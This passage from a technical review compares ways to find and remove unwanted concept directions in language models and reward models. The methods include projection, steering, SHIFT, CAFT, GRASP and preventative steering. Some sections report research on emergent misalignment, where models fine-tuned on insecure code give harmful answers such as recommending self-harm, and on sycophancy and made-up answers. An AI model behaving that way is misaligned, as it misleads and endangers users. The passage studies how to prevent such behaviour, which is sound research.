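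Party was also the concept for which Roger's method failed on GPT-J, perhaps because there were too few sentences. A direction derived from weights requires no sentences, so a shortage can't explain why it did so much worse on party than on pronouns. The difference suggests that GPT-Neo, at least, represents party less neatly than gender, though the simplifications may also be less accurate for party.

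The same method can show in advance that an edit will have side effects. Dunefsky and Cohan built a second contrast, between "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". The resulting directions were almost the same as those for "she" versus "he", with cosine similarities of 0.966 and 0.977 along two routes through the network. They therefore expect a simple edit that removes the occupational bias to also make the model worse at choosing the right pronoun.

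This approach suits some grammatical features, such as number, where the contrast between "are" and "is" should give a direction without any annotated sentences. But a choice between two particular next words can't define the passive, since "was" can begin either "was approved" or "was approving". A reward model outputs only a score, so working back from it gives a direction for everything that raises the score, including correctness. The method also ignores how the model computes where to attend, which probably matters when a verb has to agree with a distant subject.

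### Working back from the mistakes

A classifier's errors can also reveal a bias. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for features that would have to change for the classifier to correct its mistakes. Their method works on image classifiers and needs images labelled with the correct class, such as "waterbird", but no labels for the background.

They first cut the images into patches and break the patches' activations down into a small number of concept vectors, ten per class for the bird photographs. This resembles a tiny dictionary, with the extra condition that no entry or coefficient may be negative. For each misclassified image, they then change the activation a by one large step that reduces the loss L:

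a′ = a − d∇L

The weights stay as they are. What matters is which concepts the step switches on or off. Take a waterbird on land that the classifier calls a landbird. The bird's shape is already in the picture, so the step tends to add water. For a landbird over water that the classifier calls a waterbird, the step tends to remove the water. The score of a concept for the class "waterbird" is

S = ½ (net share of missed waterbirds where the step switches the concept on + net share of false waterbirds where the step switches it off)

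If the shares are 70% and 60%, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a bias, subtract it from the activation, and then restore the activation's original length.

On the bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On face photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known bias was gender, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The evidence on faces is weaker, because the random removals gave 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points.

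The concepts the method flagged on the faces correlated only weakly with gender. Judging by the patches, they had more to do with hair shape and length. Removing them still helped, so the classifier may have relied on something that the annotators' gender label only partly captures. A direction estimated from that label could have missed it.

The researchers did use known backgrounds to choose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold of 0.55, but they reused these settings on the faces without adjusting them. A more serious limit is that the method needs mistakes that break the training correlation. Marks and colleagues' classifier makes hardly any mistakes on the biased biographies, and none involves a male nurse. Finding biographies of male nurses would solve this problem, but one could then also use them to estimate the direction. Patches are also unsuited to features that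 are spread out. Vitry and colleagues suspect that this is why no single concept captured gender in a face. A passive construction extends over several words, so it would pose a similar problem for a method that cuts up text.

### Labelled directions against dictionary features

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares estimating a direction from a few labelled examples with searching a dictionary, using 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions that a language model had written for dictionary features. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 that contained the concept, and each of these cost less than $0.00006.

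The detection score below is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score combines these ratings.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
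| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Much of the dictionary's poor detection score comes from choosing the wrong feature. When the researchers picked the feature that best separated the 144 examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But the difference of means, computed from the same examples, was still better at both tasks and needed no autoencoder, so anyone who has the labels might as well use it instead.

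Without labels to identify the wanted feature, a method may find a different one, as the low score of the first principal component illustrates. A feature that shifts activations by δ in a share p of the examples adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance along its direction. If the wanted feature shifts half of the examples by 1, it adds 0.25. An unrelated difference in topic that shifts half of them by 2 adds 1, so the first component points towards the topic. A dictionary provides thousands of candidate directions instead of one, but someone then has to search them for the wanted feature.

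These results are weak evidence about grammatical features. Counting words detected the concepts almost as well as the best methods, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature descriptions are often about particular words and miss more abstract properties. A word count would be far less useful for distinguishing "was approved" from "was approving", so the ranking of the methods could differ for grammatical features. The steering test measures how well a method adds a concept, whereas correcting a bias means removing one.

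Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated autoencoders because the published feature descriptions were poor. They replaced these with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered for features likely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then tuned the steering strength separately for each match.

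On several forums, the selected features in Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had averaged 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' test. They still did worse than prompting. Features selected the same way in Llama-3.1-8B did not steer well. Part of the improvement came from simpler labels, since prompting also did better with them. But simpler labels alone wouldn't explain why features mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well the output included the concept.

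The revision shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well. Correcting a particular bias is harder, because the feature it requires may not be among the 50 best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen also used far more labels than the 144 per concept in the original test. They could use topic tags that users had already added to the posts, but nobody tags posts by grammatical voice.

Even a good feature can be hard to evaluate automatically. Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature labelled "ornithology" and asked the model for the history of Walt Disney. The model described him as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird", but the language model that rated the output scored it zero on whether it included the concept.

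### What the judge has to recognise

SHIFT involves judging features instead of labelling examples, which doesn't necessarily mean less reading. Ten passages for each of 67 features come to 670 passages, compared with the 1,000 sentences estimated earlier for a grammatical feature. The advantage is that the judge doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to automate the judging with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it the five passages that activated each feature most and the five words that the feature promoted most, and had it rate how closely the feature related to gender and to each profession. They also labelled the examples for 60 features by hand and adjusted the instructions where the ratings differed. Cohen's kappa between the human and automatic ratings was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate agreement. It may be lower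 on features that weren't used to adjust the instructions. The model tended to miss connections. If it misses a feature's connection to nursing, SHIFT will remove evidence of profession along with the bias.

A judge also has to know which property the classifier is meant to predict. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the classifier of nurses and professors on activations from Gemma-2-2B instead of Pythia-70M, it relied mainly on profession, with 86% accuracy for profession and 64% for gender. To have a bias to correct, they treated gender as the intended task and removed the profession features. With the best of their autoencoders, gender accuracy rose to 83% and profession accuracy fell to 65%. The ranking of features is the same whichever property counts as the bias, so a person has to decide which property that is.

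Grammatical features are harder to judge. Suppose the passages for one feature highlight "approved", "built" and "taken". The feature could stand for the passive, for past participles in general or for completed actions. The top passages may not show which, because they include only the text where the feature is most active. A linguist would test "The committee has approved the plan", which has the participle without the passive, and "The plan will be approved", which is passive but doesn't describe a completed action. These sentences are also labelled examples, and although a few dozen may be enough to identify one feature, somebody has to know which ones to write.

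## Suppressing the direction in a finished model

A developer who has a direction for an unwanted feature must choose whether to project it out or steer against it, and at which layers, how strongly, and on which inputs to do so. For reward models, some of these choices follow from how the model computes its score.

### The last step of a reward model

A typical open reward model reads a prompt and an answer and takes the last layer's activation h at the final token (a token is a word or part of one). It turns this activation into a score with a single dot product:

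r = w·h

The weights w form the reward head. Suppose a developer removes a share α of the activation's component along the unit vector p. The score becomes

w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(p·w)p)·h

Editing the reward head once therefore has the same effect as editing every activation, and the edited model needs no extra compute to run. No later layer can recover the feature from the surrounding words, whereas concept scrubbing had to apply LEACE at every layer to prevent this.

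Steering can't correct a bias at this point, because it shifts every score by the same amount and no answer ever overtakes another.

Projecting out the difference of means, p, at full strength (α = 1) always makes the class means equal on the examples used to compute p, so hedged and direct answers, for instance, get the same average score. A strength below 1 leaves a fraction 1 − α of the gap, and a strength above 1 reverses the gap. At α = 1.5, a model that used to score hedged answers 2 points lower would score them 1 point higher. Only experiments can show whether the gap also closes on new text and how much useful information lies along p.

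### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues projected out directions just before the reward head in five models. Two are Llama models with 8 billion parameters, one from AllenAI and one from Skywork. Two more Skywork models are based on Qwen, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa. For most biases, they estimated the directions by the difference of means, using 500 examples from each of three question sets and 1,172 from a fourth. For length, they used only the maths solutions.

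The table shows how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the projection:

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
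| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

The four newer models penalised long solutions. Their makers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and this seems to have overcorrected. DeBERTa had the older bias in favour of length. The same procedure works on both biases, because it sets p·w to zero whether it was positive or negative. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the gap between short and long solutions shrank from 25 points to about 6. The small improvement in Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't statistically significant. DeBERTa's 83.7% was almost entirely due to length, and without the length bias, the model did no better than guessing.

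The results for hedging were more uniform. In the four newer models, adding a hedge to the correct answer had lowered accuracy by 23 to 31 percentage points. After the projection, the penalty was within 2 points of zero in all four. The effect of answer position was harder to remove. On maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

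The edits mostly preserved general ability. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst, even with several directions removed together. Among the newer models, the largest drop was 1.9 points, in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

The practical benefit may be smaller than the table suggests. Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of many answers, so Fein and colleagues had each model choose among 64 solutions to the same maths question. The length edit raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, because their scores hardly depended on length among these ordinary solutions and there was little to correct.

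### What the edit removed along with the bias

After the projection, a reward model should still prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one. On maths questions they could answer, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B did so 100% of the time before the projection, and 73.6% and 59.9% of the time after it. Some loss is expected because the projection makes the average scores of direct and hedged answers equal, so if direct answers score higher in some cases, hedged ones must score higher in others.

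Ideally, suppressing the direction would make the model prefer hedged answers where it doesn't know the answer, and to some extent it does. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct form of the correct answer in 98.8% of cases where it knew the answer and 87.2% where it didn't. After suppression, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%, so its preference for directness was weaker but depended much more on what it knew. On the maths questions, the same model separated the two cases poorly, with figures of 59.9% and 50.8%.

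The best strength also differs between models. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which version scored highest. They then correlated this choice with whether the model had picked the right answer to the question. A higher correlation means better calibration:

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
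| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Suppressing the confidence directions at full strength doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced that of Skywork-Llama-8B by almost two thirds. The two Llama models were already fairly well calibrated, so the directions probably carried useful information in those models. Half strength was safe for all four models. A developer can learn how a model responds to each strength only by testing it on questions with known answers.

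An edit can also change the gaps between scores while barely affecting accuracy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the position directions lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 85.4% to 85.3%, but the average gap between the better and the worse answer shrank from 10.7 to 6.9. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as a sign that the edit removed spurious correlations. The edit could equally have removed some legitimate signal without lowering accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. The size of the gap may matter when another model is trained on the scores.

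A direction from one kind of text may also be wrong for another. The length direction came from maths solutions, where AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised long answers. On RewardBench 2, the same model already tended to score longer answers higher, and the edit increased the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. The correlation alone doesn't show whether this is a new bias, because the longer answers there may have been better.

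For open-ended prompts, the researchers estimated new directions by comparing the two longest with the two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. This took no annotation for length, but a grammatical feature could require further annotation for every new kind of text.

### Why sycophancy resisted

Fein and colleagues also tried to project out agreement with the user. The next table shows how often the reward model agreed with the user's suggestion before and after the edit, as a share of questions. The middle column covers wrong suggestions on questions the model answers correctly without a suggestion. The last column covers correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

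| Reward model and questions | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first two rows, the model became less sycophantic but also benefited much less from users who were right. Projection can't remove agreement with wrong users and keep agreement with right ones if both lie along the same direction. To check whether they do, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The probability of ranking a random example of one kind above a random example of the other was between 0.49 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. For long and short solutions, it was between 0.84 and 1.00.

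The choice of target explains part of this result. A model that ignored suggestions completely would score 0% in both columns, because the suggestions wouldn't change its answers. Removing agreement should therefore lower both scores. But developers want the model to agree only with users who are right. In the last column, the model doesn't know the answer by itself, so it may have no information about whether the user is right.

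Suppression failed in the third row, because the model gave in to users who were wrong more often than before. The direction may have represented both agreement and error, in which case removing it would make the model less sensitive to whether an answer is correct. Fein and colleagues also warn that removing one feature may shift the bias to a correlated feature.

### Subtracting a fixed vector in the early layers

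An experiment on formatting seems to contradict the good results for length and hedging. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used RM-Bench, a test that pairs correct with incorrect answers. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one on the easy split, the same formatting on the normal split, and worse formatting on the hard split. A model that ignored formatting would do equally well on all three.

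The researchers tried two edits on six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. Both edits used the same 500 pairs by GPT-4.1 mini, each consisting of an answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, and the same words without it. For the first edit, they computed the mean difference d between formatted and plain answers at each target layer and subtracted it from every activation:

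h' = h − d

For the second, they passed the activations through sparse autoencoders and set ten dictionary features to zero. They had chosen the features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was:

| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Mean difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |
| Ten dictionary features off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

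Subtracting the mean difference lowered overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching off dictionary features did much better, but most of the formatting bias remained. The gap between the easy and hard splits shrank only from 42 to 30 points.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the mean difference mixes formatting with the quality of the content, and that effective correction requires a sparse autoencoder. But their comparison doesn't test projection. Their first edit is steering, which subtracts the full formatting vector from every answer, even plain ones with no formatting to remove.

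Repeating the subtraction at several layers probably made this worse. Each layer of such a model adds to the activation it receives, so a difference removed at one layer is already largely gone at the next, where the method subtracts it again. If the difference d were the same across ten layers, a formatted answer would end up 9d away from where it should be, and a plain one 10d away. In two of the six models, accuracy rose to about 81% on the hard split but fell to about 20% on the easy split. Those models had started to favour poor formatting, which suggests that the edit was too strong.

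The examples probably aren't the cause, because the two halves of each pair had the same wording and the same pairs worked for choosing dictionary features. The choice of layers may well matter. Sun and colleagues worked in the first ten of the model's 32 layers, because the autoencoders came from the original Llama model and reproduced the reward models' activations poorly in later layers. An error introduced that early passes through many nonlinear layers, whereas an edit just before the reward head affects only one dot product. Gupta and colleagues' results on face photographs also depended on the choice of layers.

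The bias itself could also explain the difference if formatting is harder to separate from quality than length is. Fein and colleagues also tested one of the six models, AllenAI-Llama-8B, and projecting out the length direction did it little harm. Projecting the formatting direction out of this model at the last layer, using the same 500 pairs, would test the explanation directly.

The autoencoder method also needs labelled pairs, and more of them than Sun and colleagues suggest. In the model they tested, accuracy on the hard split rose by 9.2 points with 500 pairs but only 1.4 with 100, although they consider 100 pairs comparable to 500. With 50 pairs, it rose by 0.8 points and accuracy on the normal split fell by 4.6.

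Reusing another model's features reduces the need for labelled examples but is risky. Features chosen on a Skywork model raised the score of another model, Tulu, from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard split, but lowered it from 73.8% to 63.4% on the normal split, where formatting plays no part.

### Removing several directions at once

A developer may want to correct several faults together. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,203 pairs of answers in 13 categories. The worse answer in each pair has a flaw that a reward model might miss, such as a made-up legal authority or a missing caveat. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys prepared the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results.

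For each of eight reward models, the researchers chose the three or four legal categories where it did worst. They computed one mean-difference direction per category from the training pairs the model had ranked wrongly, and removed all of these directions from the reward head.

Directions for related flaws usually overlap, so projecting them out one after another doesn't remove them all. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the reward head is w = (1, 1, 1), removing v₁ from w leaves (0, 1, 1). Removing v₂ then leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which has a component along v₁ again. This can be avoided by first replacing the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing those leaves (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both v₁ and v₂. Fein and colleagues did the same when they combined their directions.

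Average accuracy on the targeted categories rose from 62% to 86% across the eight models, based on the results for each model, though the paper's text gives a somewhat smaller gain. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general data, reached about 70%. In the remaining categories, average accuracy rose by one point but fell in three of the models. A small number of expert labels was enough for the improvement in the targeted categories, since the training set had only about 20 pairs per legal category and the method used only the ones the model got wrong.

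Selecting only wrongly ranked pairs guarantees a positive cosine between the direction and the reward head, w. In every selected pair the flawed answer has the higher score, so the difference between the two activations has a positive dot product with w. The average difference therefore does too, even if the differences are otherwise random. Liu and colleagues report that the selection raises the average cosine from −0.05 to 0.24, and they take this as evidence that these pairs better isolate what the model wrongly rewards. The improvement on new pairs is much better evidence that the directions capture real flaws.

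Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a part that reflects general polish and a remainder. Removing the polish lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They infer that the two parts interact.

A reward head that only adds up contributions could produce the same pattern. Suppose polish and the remainder each give a flawed answer 2 points, while its poorer content takes away 1, so that it leads by 3. Removing either part still leaves it 1 point ahead, so the ranking changes only when both are removed and it falls 1 point behind.

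Liu and colleagues chose strengths from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edit reversed a direction's effect instead of only removing it. At 2.5, the model penalises movement along each direction one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward it. This could help against the flaws in the test, but it could also penalise a good answer that shares some of the features.

The RM-Bench results don't rule out such harm here, because the researchers took them into account when choosing the strength and report only the hard split. Sun and colleagues' failed subtraction also improved accuracy on that split, even though the models lost most of their ability to judge content. The stable results in the untargeted categories are more reassuring. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both papers, fell only from 91.2% to 89.6% in those categories. So removing mean differences at the last layer doesn't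 have to ruin a reward model, although these directions were for flaws other than formatting.

### Editing only when a detector fires

All these edits apply to every input, but a detector can restrict them to the inputs it flags. This matters most for steering, which otherwise also shifts inputs that the bias doesn't affect.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied language models that rate answers from 1 to 10. They added irrelevant cues to the answers, such as a note that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Unfavourable notes like this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by 1.56 points on average. A note that 92% had found the answer helpful also lowered them, by about 0.5. The researchers compared each version with the same answer without a note. Comparing the favourable note with the unfavourable one would have missed whatever makes both lower the rating.

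They estimated directions from the answers whose ratings had changed substantially, and steered at a single layer. Subtracting the direction from affected answers returned the ratings nearly to their original values, and adding it to clean answers lowered their ratings. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. Directions for a different cue had an effect between the two, so the biases partly overlap.

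The researchers chose the layer where they could best separate answers with the cue from answers without it. They set the strength to the largest shift that kept at least 93% of the outputs valid and left the ranking of the answers reasonably intact. The strengths ranged from 2.19 for one cue at layer 7 to 75.75 for another at layer 31, so the setting for one bias can't be inferred from the setting for another. Each search took about 100 runs of the model.

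Xu and colleagues present the steering as a test of causation, not as a way to correct judges. They subtracted the direction only from answers they already knew were affected. A developer wouldn't know which answers were affected, and subtracting the direction from every answer would probably inflate the ratings of clean ones.

They did build a predictor that could serve as a detector. It uses the activation's components along the bias directions to predict whether a cue will lower the rating by at least one point. On three question sets not used in training, it correctly ranked a random affected answer against a random unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

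As a rough estimate, 82% means the predictor can catch 74% of the affected answers while wrongly flagging 26% of the others, assuming its scores for the two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. If 100 out of 1,000 answers were affected, the predictor would flag 74 of them, along with 234 answers whose ratings were fair. About three quarters of the corrections would then go to answers that didn't need one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the affected answers.

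Projection makes false alarms less harmful. Let c be the average component along p in clean answers. The edit

h' = h − (p·h − c)p

sets every answer to this normal value. A clean answer is already close to it and changes little, so a developer might not need a detector at all. Steering would move the same answer by the full amount.

A detector also needs its own labels. Xu and colleagues got theirs by having the judge rate each answer with and without the cue. A program can produce both versions when the cue is an added sentence, but to test whether a judge penalises the passive voice, someone would first have to rewrite the answers in the active voice without changing anything else.

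## Using the direction during training

Projecting a feature out of a trained model removes evidence the model relies on without replacing it. Applying the projection during training instead forces the model to learn the task without that feature.

A made-up classifier that separates nurses from professors can learn to rely mostly on gender. Let profession be +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and gender +1 for women and −1 for men. The activation has two entries, profession and three times gender. The training data contains only female nurses, with activation (1, 3), and male professors, with (−1, −3). The target scores are 10 for nurses and −10 for professors. Starting from weights of zero and using squared error, gradient descent settles on the weights (1, 3), because each step moves the weights along the line through these two activations. Nine of a female nurse's ten points then come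 from gender, and a male nurse scores 1 − 9 = −8.

Projecting gender out of the finished classifier raises the male nurse's score to 1. The score is now correctly positive, but any opposing influence of more than one point would make it negative. If the projection is active during training, the weights become (10, 0) and the male nurse scores 10. SHIFT's optional retraining step works this way, and it added 13 points to worst-group accuracy on the real data for nurses and professors.

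### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) applies the same idea to language models that a developer trains further on a narrow dataset. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe a procedure that comes to four steps:

1. Find candidate directions. One option is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract its old activations from its new ones, and take the principal components of the differences. The other is to use the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.
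2. Have a person read the texts that score highest or lowest on each candidate and pick the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, projecting the chosen directions out on every forward pass.
4. Run the resulting model without the projection.

The projection also changes what earlier layers learn. If later layers receive Ph, where P = I − ppᵀ, the chain rule gives

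∂L/∂h = P · ∂L/∂(Ph)

This gradient has no component along p, so the training examples don't push earlier layers to move activations along p. But the original model's use of the feature returns once the projection is turned off. CAFT can therefore stop a model from acquiring a bias in fine-tuning, but it isn't designed to remove one the model already had.

The researchers tested CAFT on two multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue in every training example. In the first, the model had to pick the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically and ignore a link between gender and profession, which the test sentences reversed. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), reports that ablating autoencoder features eliminated the model's reliance on this link.

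The second task put two questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, into one prompt, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. The workshop version succeeded in 10 of 16 settings. In the later work, accuracy on the reversed test rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

In one of the failures, the two questions were about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, and kh4dien and colleagues found it difficult to isolate features for such closely related grammatical concepts. CAFT doesn't use labelled sentences, so a lack of them didn't directly cause this failure, but labelled pairs might still have helped. Singular and plural phrases like those Brinkmann and colleagues used are easy to write and would give a direction for grammatical number without searching a dictionary of features.

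The third test concerned emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security holes may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. The researchers wanted a model that still wrote insecure code, as it was trained to, but otherwise behaved normally. Some of the directions they removed responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

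CAFT with principal components cut misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen model and 6-fold in a Mistral model. The abstract of the conference paper, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, reports a tenfold reduction with no loss of performance on the training task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable figures for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the share of code with security holes, which the model was trained to write, also fell from 93.9% to 84.8%. That share was 39.9% before fine-tuning, so CAFT kept about 83% of the increase. The 4.0% excludes incoherent answers; with them included, 59.1% of answers were misaligned before correction.

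The choice of directions matters. Directions that a person picked reduced misalignment more than random directions or the top-ranked ones. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model that reads medical records. Blocking artefact-related features during fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

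### When training finds another route

Blocking a direction doesn't determine what the model learns instead. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran into this problem with a penalty on autoencoder features. They selected features that made the original model misaligned when they steered towards them and made a misaligned model behave better when they steered away. During fine-tuning, they compared each selected feature's activity z with its activity in a frozen copy of the original model:

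L = L_task + λ · (average of Σ max(0, z − z_original)²)

If the original activity is 2, the penalty is 9λ for an activity of 5 and zero for an activity of 1. For features where a decrease is associated with misalignment, the sign is reversed. Across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. But with prolonged training the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

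Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to projection for a different reason. The original model may need the unwanted feature for legitimate purposes, so they only try to stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and looks at how each weight matrix has changed. The largest component of the change has the form uvᵀ, where v is the input pattern it responds to and u is the direction it writes to. They then discard the fine-tuned weights, start again, and remove this component from every gradient G:

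G' = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

After three passes through the insecure code, the model gave no misaligned answers and 92.3% of its code had security holes. GRASP did better than a variant that estimated the direction from labelled answers using the difference of means. With the variant, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass and 3.3% after two.

GRASP uses no labels, but it assumes that the original model predicts the unwanted correlation poorly, so that the correlation produces larger gradients than the task does. This excludes many ordinary biases. Code written with malicious intent probably meets the condition, but the link between nurses and women may not, nor may grammatical constructions that are common in a particular genre, because a language model has already learned these from ordinary text.

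### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, the opposite of CAFT, adds the unwanted direction while the model trains. The direction is usually a persona vector, which represents a trait such as sycophancy or making things up. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, obtained one for "evil" by having the model answer the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be helpful. They kept the answers that a language model judged to match the instructions and took the difference of means. The instructions serve as labels, so the examples take little work to label.

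Suppose fitting the training data requires activations to move 5 units along the vector. If steering supplies all 5, the weights don't have to learn the shift, and the trait is absent once steering stops. If steering supplies 3, the weights learn the other 2. If it supplies 7, they learn −2, and the model ends up with less of the trait than before training. Chen and Arditi (2025) saw something like the last case in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*. When they steered a model during training on harmless medical data, its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their original levels to about zero.

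Projecting out an unwanted direction can also push activations towards the trait by accident. If the original model's activations have a component of −4 along that direction, setting it to 0 moves them 4 units towards the trait. This may be part of why CAFT works. Setting the component to its normal average instead would avoid the shift.

Chen and Arditi also compared steering during training with steering a finished model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made up more answers to other questions. When they steered strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79% with steering during training, compared with 37% with steering the finished model. This is good evidence for steering during training, though it comes from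 one model and one trait.

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with methods that don't use a direction. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of bad code or bad advice. The figures below are averages over the four:

| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
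| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| An instruction to be evil | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The last column should stay high, because the data teach bad answers in the trained domain. Preventative steering interfered with this learning, but the good examples didn't. The researchers selected these examples from ordinary questions and answers, keeping those that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than a normal model did. They also removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

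Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. On school maths, normal training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. This is probably because the model has to generate the answers it learns from while the vector is active.

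Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found much weaker suppression than Chen and Arditi did. Fine-tuning had raised sycophancy and hallucination to between 89% and 100% in three models, and they were still between 28% and 95% at the strongest steering setting. Much of the difference may be because Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them.

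The instruction to be evil, known as inoculation prompting, may be useful for features that are hard to label because, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), it requires only a description of the unwanted behaviour. For example, a developer can describe the passive voice in one sentence. The method worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter model shown in the table. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the trait can return when the same instruction appears after training, sometimes more strongly than in a model trained without the instruction.

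### A penalty in the reward

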